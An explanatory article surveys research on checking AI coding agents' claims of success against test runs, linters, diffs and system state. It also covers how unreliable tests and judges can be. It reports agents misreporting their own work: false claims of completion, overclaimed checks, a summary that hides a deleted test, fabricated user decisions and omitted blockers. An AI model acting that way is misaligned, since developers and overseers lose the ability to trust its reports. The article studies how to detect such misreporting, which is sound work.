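# Checking AI coding agents' claims of success against tests, static analysis and code diffs

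## What does it mean to check an agent's claim against external evidence?

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it reports that a programming task is finished. A developer gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and gets back changed code and a work report, which is the agent's account of what it did and achieved. The work report is usually the agent's last message or the description of a pull request (a proposed change awaiting a project's approval). In it, the agent typically claims that the bug is fixed, the tests pass or a review is complete.

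In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and agents on public software projects. They observe that an agent's report on its work is often all a developer reads before accepting a change, and all a later agent has to go on when it resumes the job. They also found that false or unsupported claims are common in these reports.

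Checking a claim against external evidence means comparing it with a record or result produced independently of the agent's statement, such as a test run or a list of the changed lines. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call success "verifiable" if one can check it "by evidence outside the model's own narrative". External evidence is needed because, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent's decision to submit, its consistency across attempts and its assessment of its own work all come from the process being judged. An agent can therefore repeat the same wrong repair across attempts and be confident in it each time.

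### What a coding agent leaves behind

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model. The harness keeps an action log, also called a transcript or trajectory, which records every command and tool call and its result. The log usually contains the agent's messages and reasoning too, but only the commands and their results are external evidence, because the messages and reasoning are the agent's own statements.

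*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a single attempt can leave behind: a patch, the build result, the names of failed tests, error traces, the tool-call history, time and memory measurements, and reviewers' comments.

A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and checks the result. The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether the result is right, often just an expected value a programmer wrote down. Evaluators sometimes grade with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works.

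Static analysis examines code without running it. Compilers do some of this when they translate a program. Type checkers look for operations applied to the wrong kind of data, linters flag suspicious or untidy code, and security scanners search for known kinds of weakness.

A diff, or patch, lists the lines added and removed between two versions of the code. System state is the condition of files, databases and running services after the agent finishes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard example, which comes from outside programming. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

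An agent can gather external evidence itself. Under the annotation rules in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), an agent performs verification when it runs tests, compiles or lints the finished code, queries a service it has set up or inspects a file it has produced. A remark such as "looks correct" does not count, nor does the call that declares the task complete. A test runner's output is external evidence even if the agent started the run, but the agent's later statement about that output is a claim.

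These kinds of evidence are easy to combine. Anthropic sketches an evaluation for an agent that must fix a security flaw that lets users log in with an empty password. Two tests try empty and missing passwords, and a linter, a type checker and a security scanner analyze the code. A state check looks for a blocked login in the security log, and a tool-call check shows whether the agent read the relevant files and ran the tests.

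### How far the checks are deterministic

A deterministic check gives the same result every time it runs on the same code in the same environment. Most of the checks above are meant to be deterministic, though in practice tests only approximate this. Determinism is their main advantage over asking a person or another model for an opinion.

Some tests are flaky: they pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) describe a test that starts a timer, waits one second and checks that the measured time is within ten milliseconds of one second. The test passed 100 times out of 100 on an idle machine, but failed 6 times out of 100 when the researchers put the machine under load. Such a test can reject correct work, which is a false fail. Flakiness can also let wrong work through,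 which is a false pass.

Flaky tests are uncommon but hard to rule out. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran each of 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times and found 7,571 flaky ones, just under 0.9%. In 59% of these, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran. Another 28% came from faults in the test infrastructure, such as a failed installation, and most of the rest came from network access and randomness. They estimate that it takes about 170 reruns, on average, to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky, which hardly anyone does for a routine bug fix.

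The condition "in the same environment" is harder to meet. Software relies on packages and services that other people maintain, and builds or tests can break when these change from what the original build expected. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) calls this dependency drift. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Reviewers had examined the tasks closely before release, yet 28 needed repair. Drift affected 43% of those 28, and 29% were affected by limits on resources such as memory and time, or by other features of the environment.

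A check can also give the same wrong result every time. *SWE-bench* is a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with a repair known to be correct. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) applied the correct repairs to 50 of these tasks in its own test setup, with no model involved, and 23 failed consistently. In nine of the 23, the setup used a test runner that the projects, Django and SymPy, do not use. Smaller differences in setup can also change scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model with the same harness and tasks scored 6 percentage points higher when its containers had unlimited resources than under strict limits.

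In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests behind 1,929 archived verdicts on agents' patches, six times for each patch. Only two gave unstable results. Another 23 (1.19%) disagreed with the archive in all six runs. In seven of these cases, the list of required tests had since been revised, and in nine, the tests fetched a web address that the isolated rerun could not reach. The last seven remain unexplained, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the software images in which the tests ran changed 16 verdicts (0.83%).

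On this evidence, repeating a well-prepared test run in a fixed environment nearly always gives the same result, and most of the risk comes from unnoticed changes to the environment. Jarmak therefore ties each verdict to one exact version of the code, so that any later edit invalidates it. Anyone reading a failure also needs to know its cause, because if the test program could not start, the agent has neither passed nor failed.

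### Four questions about one finished task

Four conclusions about an agent's work can be true or false in almost any combination: that its report is true, that the work is correct, that the agent is competent at such tasks, and that it accurately assessed how well it had done. A reader who sees "done" at the end of the report easily draws all four at once.

An agent's report can be accurate even when its work failed. *AgentSWE* (2026), which benchmarks coding agents on building or improving other agents, compared final reports with the action logs and delivered files. These records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An evaluator who scored only the work would give those 21 agents no credit for telling the user that it was incomplete or had failed.

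An agent can also do the work correctly but report it inaccurately. In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent correctly created four new to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) describes an experiment on how models interpret the results of checks. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, yet 16 responses misstated facts.

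Agents commonly misreport their work in two ways. False success is claiming to have completed a task when the final state of the system shows otherwise. Overclaiming is reporting work that the agent's action log shows it did not do. An agent can overclaim even when its code is correct, for instance by saying it ran the whole test suite when it ran only one test file.

An agent's competence is how often it succeeds, so its result on one task is little evidence of it. Agents vary from run to run, and Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Averages over a whole benchmark vary too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used. Any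 such score also reflects both the model and the harness.

Whether an agent knew how well it had done depends on its grounds for the claim and its confidence in it. Suppose an agent writes "all tests pass" without having run them, and a later run shows that they do pass. The claim is true and the work may be fine, but the agent was guessing. If agents state probabilities, evaluators can measure calibration and discrimination over many tasks. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so tasks given a 70% chance of success should succeed about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank successes above failures, whatever their absolute level.

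### A hypothetical example: the date parser

In an invented example, a British company's invoicing program reads the date 05/12/2026 as 12 May, when the customer meant 5 December. A developer asks an agent to fix the parser, the part of the program that turns written dates into calendar dates. The agent reports, "fixed, all 48 tests pass, no lint errors, only the parser was changed".

That one line contains at least four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

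| Claim | Evidence to inspect | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "All 48 tests pass" | A fresh run of the test suite on the delivered code; the action log, for what the agent ran and when | A failing test, or a count other than 48 |
| "No lint errors" | The linter's complete output, under the project's own settings | An error anywhere in the code the claim covers |
| "Only the parser was changed" | The diff and the list of new files; system state for anything outside the project | A change in any other file or setting |
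| "Fixed" | The original request; a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new; the rest of the suite; the version in use | A date within the request that the program still misreads |

The claim about the tests covers how many ran, whether they passed, and which version of the code they ran on. The number matters because, as Jarmak notes, a test runner can signal success after finding no tests. The version matters because the agent may have edited the parser after its last test run, so the log would show a pass for an earlier version of the code. If the suite had 49 tests that morning, the diff will show which one is missing. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) warns in its instructions for evaluators that tests may have become weaker during the work.

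Dates can also make test results unreliable. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) lists midnight in the UTC time zone and daylight saving among the causes of flaky tests, and *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) describes tests that rely on the machine's local time. A parser test that involves "today" could pass in London in the afternoon and fail on a server elsewhere that night. Running the test again with a different clock setting is a simple precaution.

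The claim about lint errors looks like the easiest to settle, if someone reads the full output. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered a linter's output down to a line showing that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but that line establishes only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error.

A diff can verify most of the claim "only the parser was changed", but it covers only what the version-control system compares. If the agent upgraded a package on the machine to make the tests pass, the diff may not show it, while the action log contains the installation command and the system state includes the new package. The claim can also be false but harmless, as when the agent also adds a test for the bug, which most reviewers would welcome.

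No single check can settle the claim that a bug is "fixed". The best start is a test that reproduces the complaint, failing on the old code and passing on the new. This establishes the behaviour for the date in the test. But suppose the company also has American customers, for whom 05/12/2026 means 12 May, and the agent reversed the order of day and month for everybody. The new test would still pass, and so would the 48 old ones if none of them covers an American invoice. Whether the bug is fixed then depends on what the developer wanted, which neither the linter nor the diff shows.

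Correct code in the repository also may not have reached customers. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the older version.

A single misread date within the scope of the request refutes the claim that the date parser is "fixed", while each passing check supports the claim only for the conditions it covered. Yang and colleagues propose that agents reflect this in their reports by naming the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. For the date parser, such a report might read: "The parser now reads 05/12/2026 as 5 December. The 48 existing tests and one new test pass on the final version. I have not checked invoices that put the month first."

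## How often do agents report success they did not achieve?

Published estimates range from about 2% to 76%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some took tasks that an agent had failed and counted how many it had reported as done. Others looked for false statements in everyday sessions or reports, where much of the work had gone well.

### Benchmarks that record the final state

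A benchmark can measure false success directly, because a program checks the final state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the outcomes on two benchmarks. Neither benchmark involves software repair, although the agents in one of them work by writing code.

The benchmark tau2-bench simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes records, and a program then checks whether the database ended up as the task required. Advani examined 9,876 published runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's closing message contained a phrase announcing completion, such as "all set", and no phrase admitting failure or handing the customer to someone else. This gave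 616 false successes, 753 admitted failures and 361 unclear cases. People who labelled 200 of the runs agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may expose a false claim during the conversation. Advani offers this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind, had 15 false successes, and also differs from the others in other ways.

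The share of failures reported as successes varied even more between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking that it had.

AppWorld, the other benchmark, sets tasks in personal apps, such as email, payments and music. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could read the claim without interpreting prose. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

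That figure covers a narrow group of runs. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success on finishing, as well as 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all now old. The rate was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%), and higher on Spotify tasks (94.5%) than on Amazon ones (65.2%). Advani suggests that an agent can plausibly claim to have finished a Spotify task after only reading data, while a missing order or payment is harder to hide.

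When an agent reports "done", the developer's risk is the share of such reports that are false, not the share of failures reported as successes. The 616 false successes make up 6.2% of all tau2-bench runs, including the successful ones. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of all completion claims were false. The risk grows as tasks get harder. If the same agents had failed half their tasks and misreported the same share of those failures, about 26% of their completion claims would have been false.

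### Rates in developers' own sessions

Ordinary software work has no answer key, so researchers have to judge an agent's claims from the session log or from the developer's reactions.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes found, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success or completion too early. Breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could carry more than one label. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

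The 22.58% is therefore a share of complaints, and it leaves out every false claim that the developer missed or worked around without objecting. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so even if each came from a different session, at most 18% of sessions contained a misreport that the developer objected to.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment episodes per user message fell, but the share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. Agents did not necessarily misreport more often, because the share of other problems, such as faulty code, was falling. When Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group.

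Yang and colleagues examined reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who opted in to logging, and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author compared these with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or unsupported.

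Annotators labeled a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it asserted more than the records supported. A missing test was not enough. Of the 162 reports, 100 contained two or more unfaithful claims. But the results of a later test on 2,356 claims from these reports imply that only about 484, or one in five, were unfaithful.

In Yang and colleagues' opening example, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and said the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The agent had made the edit it described, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only when challenged, and found that it threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

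To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

Overstated task success accounts for 235 claims (69.3%), including the one about the database. In 110 of them, the agent claimed to have covered everything when a required part was missing or some instance of the problem remained. In 71, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

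Misreported observations, such as the wrong count of to-do items described earlier, account for 45 claims (13.3%). Another 42 (12.4%) are faulty technical explanations. When an audio program had gone silent, one agent stated as fact that a particular function was the cause, though nothing it had observed isolated that function. The remaining category, misattributed evidence, has 28 claims (8.3%), in which the work or result is real but belongs to something other than what the report names. One agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

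These shares describe errors that users noticed and agents acknowledged, so the mix in the 435 sampled reports may differ. Resolving such an error took a median of three more user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, searched for serious cases. Transluce had the model Claude Opus 5 read whole sessions and look for "overselling", which means leading a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the log supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate account. A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

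Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own work, or about 1% of the two sets combined. Zhang's summary gives "around 2%" for some 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone.

The worked examples in Transluce's instructions to the judge vary widely in severity. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and committed a file of the user's "decisions" for other agents to follow. In a mild case, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. With mild cases included, the rates rise to 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions.

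### Why 2%, 37% and 76% do not conflict

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed runs | A closing message that claims completion | 45% airline, 48% retail, 3% telecom |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded status | A status of "success" | 75.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misalignment episodes, all raised by a developer | The agent misreporting its own work | 22.58% |
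| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Sessions | Any overselling; severe overselling | 34.7%; 1.8% |
| Transluce, own work | Sessions | Any overselling; severe overselling | 5.7%; 0.1% |

The 37% and the 2% come from the same collection of sessions, and severity accounts for nearly all of the gap. When Transluce includes mild cases, its rate is within three percentage points of Yang and colleagues' figure. The two measures still differ in ways that partly offset each other. Transluce's judge read whole sessions, which gave it more chances to find a misleading claim than a single report would. Yang and colleagues also counted wrong numbers and mistaken explanations that might not change a user's plans.

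The 76% has a different denominator because it covers only failed tasks, where any claim of success is false. Including successful tasks would lower the figure. For example, an agent that failed 10% of its tasks and reported success on 76% of those failures would make a false claim on 7.6% of all tasks.

The models differ too. The AppWorld runs used models from around 2024, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 3,741 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling. Transluce warns against comparing models on its data because developers gave them different tasks, so these results shouldn't be read as a trend. Overselling also varied by setting. Transluce used the same rubric for both sets of sessions and found overselling six times as common in SWE-chat as in its own work. Differences in users, tasks, models and project rules could all have contributed.

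These studies also share data. Tang and colleagues drew 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 challenged claims among episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate populations would be. Developers who publish their sessions are likely to be early adopters, and none of the three studies covers much private company code beyond Transluce's own.

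The figure of roughly one in three is the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust a report, because it comes from reports that were not selected for failure or complaint. The 1.8% figure better indicates how often an overstatement is flagrant or does serious damage.

### Asking another model whether the agent succeeded

Checking logs by hand is slow, so evaluators often ask a second language model, called a judge, to read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani's results suggest that using a judge is a weak substitute for checking the final state.

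Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 tau2-bench runs, using several versions of the instructions. The judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded 0.65, even with the benchmark's own specification of the task. The best judge, Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.640.

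Confident language swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that claimed completion 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs that admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. Even among failed runs, every judge tended to rate those that admitted failure as less successful than those that claimed success. Using such scores as a reward would train agents to sound confident.

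The language is only part of the explanation. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640, which is still poor. When the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tool outputs, none scored above 0.605. They were also bad at telling from the tool outputs whether the agent had made the right changes.

Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the best judge scored only 0.54, but this is much weaker evidence because the test set contained 100 false successes, 100 admitted failures and no successful runs. A judge that recognised every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

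As an alternative, Advani trained small statistical classifiers on the wording of past runs. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks held out of its training data. It learns what false successes tend to look like and does not check the database either. Its score fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious tenth of runs caught 72% of false successes with this classifier and 13% with the best judge. These figures exaggerate the difference because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's, where even a perfect judge could have caught only 22% of them by flagging a tenth of runs.

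Yang and colleagues got far better results from a language model by having it check a work report against the log of everything that came before it. Their FaithDetector, built on GPT-6 Astra, picks out the checkable claims, looks for the part of the log that bears on each, and returns a verdict with the evidence and its reasons. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are justified, with recall, the share of real problems found.

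For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. This baseline scored 80.42%. The percentages imply that FaithDetector missed about 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline missed about 195 and raised 78.

One claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a package installer that normally creates a certain file. The file was absent before the installation, which then succeeded, and the agent reported that the installer had generated it. The annotators accepted this as a reasonable inference, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked whether the file was there.

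The 0.65 and 93% figures come from different tasks, so they do not show that FaithDetector solved the problem that Advani's judges could not. Those judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, which depended on a database they could not query. FaithDetector has to decide whether the log supports a particular statement, and the annotators who set the right answers worked from the same kind of log. Yang and colleagues did not score claims that the records could not settle. The two measures are also on different scales, and GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-4o or Sonnet 4.5. Since the baseline reached 80% with a single open question, the newer model and the easier task probably explain much of the improvement, while the claim-by-claim procedure accounts for the last 13 points or so.

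The prevalence figures from Transluce and from Tang and colleagues also depend on language models reading logs. In both studies, the model had to quote evidence for its verdict, and people checked a sample. That makes the figures more trustworthy than an opinion given without evidence on whether the agent succeeded, but a reader can judge only what the log records. If an agent says that a website works and never opened it, a reader of the log can show that the claim is unsupported, but would have to open the site to find out whether it works.

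### Obstacles left out of the report

Most of these sessions predate the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's safety documentation for the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

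Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that some early testers found the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens.

An omission can be harder to detect than a false statement. In one SWE-chat session that Zhang reproduces, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had removed a failing test. In its summary for the user, it said the integration tests had been converted, with a tick beside the heading, and listed 16 converted tests in the affected file without mentioning the one it had deleted.

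The count of 16 could be accurate, and someone who checked only that number would find nothing wrong. Transluce had the same difficulty on a larger scale, because showing that an agent left something out requires checking the entire session. To catch the deleted test, a reviewer would have to find the removal in the log or the diff, then check whether the agent's report mentioned it.

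## What does a passing test suite establish?

Benchmarks for coding agents run the finished code against tests and record only a pass or a fail. A pass is better evidence than the agent's word, but it doesn't fully establish that the bug is fixed. Some correct work also fails the tests.

### How test-based grading works

Many of these benchmarks follow SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports described earlier. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, explain how it grades. The full collection has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved, and their own fix serves as the reference patch. Grading takes five steps:

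1. The evaluator restores the project to the version that still had the problem. This is the frozen repository.
2. The agent receives the frozen repository and the text of the issue, but not the tests that will grade it. Its diff becomes the candidate patch.
3. The evaluator applies the candidate patch to the frozen repository, together with the changes that the developers made to the test files when they fixed the problem.
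4. The evaluator runs those test files. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so the candidate patch has to turn them from fail to pass. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing.
5. The task counts as resolved only if all these tests pass.

In the date-parser example, the new test for 05/12/2026 would be a fail-to-pass test and the 48 existing ones would be pass-to-pass tests. The existing tests catch regressions, which are faults a change introduces into code that used to work.

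A passing test suite establishes that the tested version of the code, in the environment where it ran, gave the expected outputs for the inputs tested. It gives no direct evidence about other inputs or environments, or about effects that the tests don't check.

A test's result can even depend on the order of events within one run. Gao describes a check that zstd, a compression library, decodes an empty file without requesting any memory. The faulty version requested four bytes the first time it decoded such a file and none after a warm-up. A test that ran after the warm-up would therefore pass despite the fault.

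### The oracle problem

The right answer that a test's oracle relies on has to come from somewhere. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function should return "false" for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but whoever writes the test has to know that rule.

Code can also pass a few tests while following the wrong rule. A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year would pass tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but give the wrong answer for 1900.

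Barr, Harman and colleagues survey research on this difficulty in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). They define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Researchers have tried to automate the decision with formal specifications, models of the system, and contracts, which state conditions that a piece of code must meet. Metamorphic testing checks how outputs relate to each other when nobody knows the correct value of any one of them. For example, adding 400 to a year must not change whether it is a leap year. The faulty divide-by-4 function also satisfies that relation, so this check would miss its error. Barr and colleagues say that where automated methods fall short, a person is the final source of information about correct behaviour.

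People may also disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, because different engineers or users may expect different behaviour. For example, 05/12/2026 usually means 5 December to a British user and 12 May to an American one.

Coding benchmarks avoid the problem by adopting the expectations of the developers who fixed the issue. But those developers wrote their tests to confirm one patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that such tests were never designed to separate all correct solutions from all incorrect ones.

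A fail-to-pass test can therefore accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SWEPATCHTEST* from Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. A test written by the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch. Lu and colleagues then ran it on many other agent-written patches for the same issue, which they labelled correct or incorrect using the project's official tests. The model's test rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones. It did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests do not. The issue mentioned neither requirement, so even the official labels depend partly on details that nobody had requested.

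### Wrong patches that pass

Wang and colleagues measured false passes on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks after hiring 93 developers to filter out those with unsuitable tests. Three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, had produced 877 patches that the benchmark counted as correct.

Wang and colleagues first ran each project's whole test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project without affecting its grade. After excluding flaky tests and tests of coding style, the researchers found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests for the issue but failed an existing test of the function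 that decodes that format.

To find faults that even the whole suite missed, they used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for different results. Their tool, PatchDiff, compares the candidate patch with the reference patch. It traces which functions lead into the changed code and selects up to ten of them. For each, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least one of 20 runs with the other.

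PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from their reference patches, and the full test suites had missed the difference in 215 of these. But a difference is not necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy failed to create a point and reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch removed the error by turning off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. PatchDiff produced a test that tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference patch correctly rejected the point, but the agent's patch accepted it.

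In half of the 22 wrong patches, as in this one, the agent did what was asked but broke something else. Six others fixed the problem for only some inputs. Eight of the 22 were wrong because of an extra change that was not in the reference patch, so unrequested changes are worth checking in a review.

The undecided cases are further examples of the oracle problem. In one, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. Both patches stopped the crash, but the reference patch kept the reloaded figure's drawing surface available, while the agent's patch left that field empty. The issue didn't mention the drawing surface, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the developers would have minded the empty field.

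They extrapolate from the 22 certain errors to estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6.4 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing what the developers wanted, and more tests alone would not remove it.

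Yu and colleagues applied a more aggressive method, SWE-ABS, to newer agents. They collected 11,041 patches that passed the original tests from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and used GPT-5 to write harder tests in two stages.

In its first stage, SWE-ABS looks for code that the tests never run. It looks at the function or class that the reference patch changed and uses program slicing to find the lines that can affect the changed lines or be affected by them. It then measures which of these lines the tests run and has the model write tests for the rest.

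A test can run a line of code without detecting that its result is wrong, so the second stage uses mutation testing, which plants deliberate faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. In SWE-ABS, the model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the existing tests. A majority vote of three language-model judgements then determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch. SWE-ABS adds a test to reject any mutant that passes despite behaving differently, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent mutant.

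The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%). Scores across the 30 agents fell by an average of 14.56 points, and the leading agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. At least one previously accepted patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The mutants contributed more to this total than the slicing did. GPT-5's initial tests rejected patches in 190 tasks, covering the missed lines raised that to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

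Yu and colleagues illustrate the result with a Django task about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent-written patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used only a text password. They fail the new test, which also uses other types, such as a number. But the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, was only to change how Django starts the other program and hands over the password. Calling the 25 patches wrong assumes that they were required to handle non-text passwords as the reference patch does.

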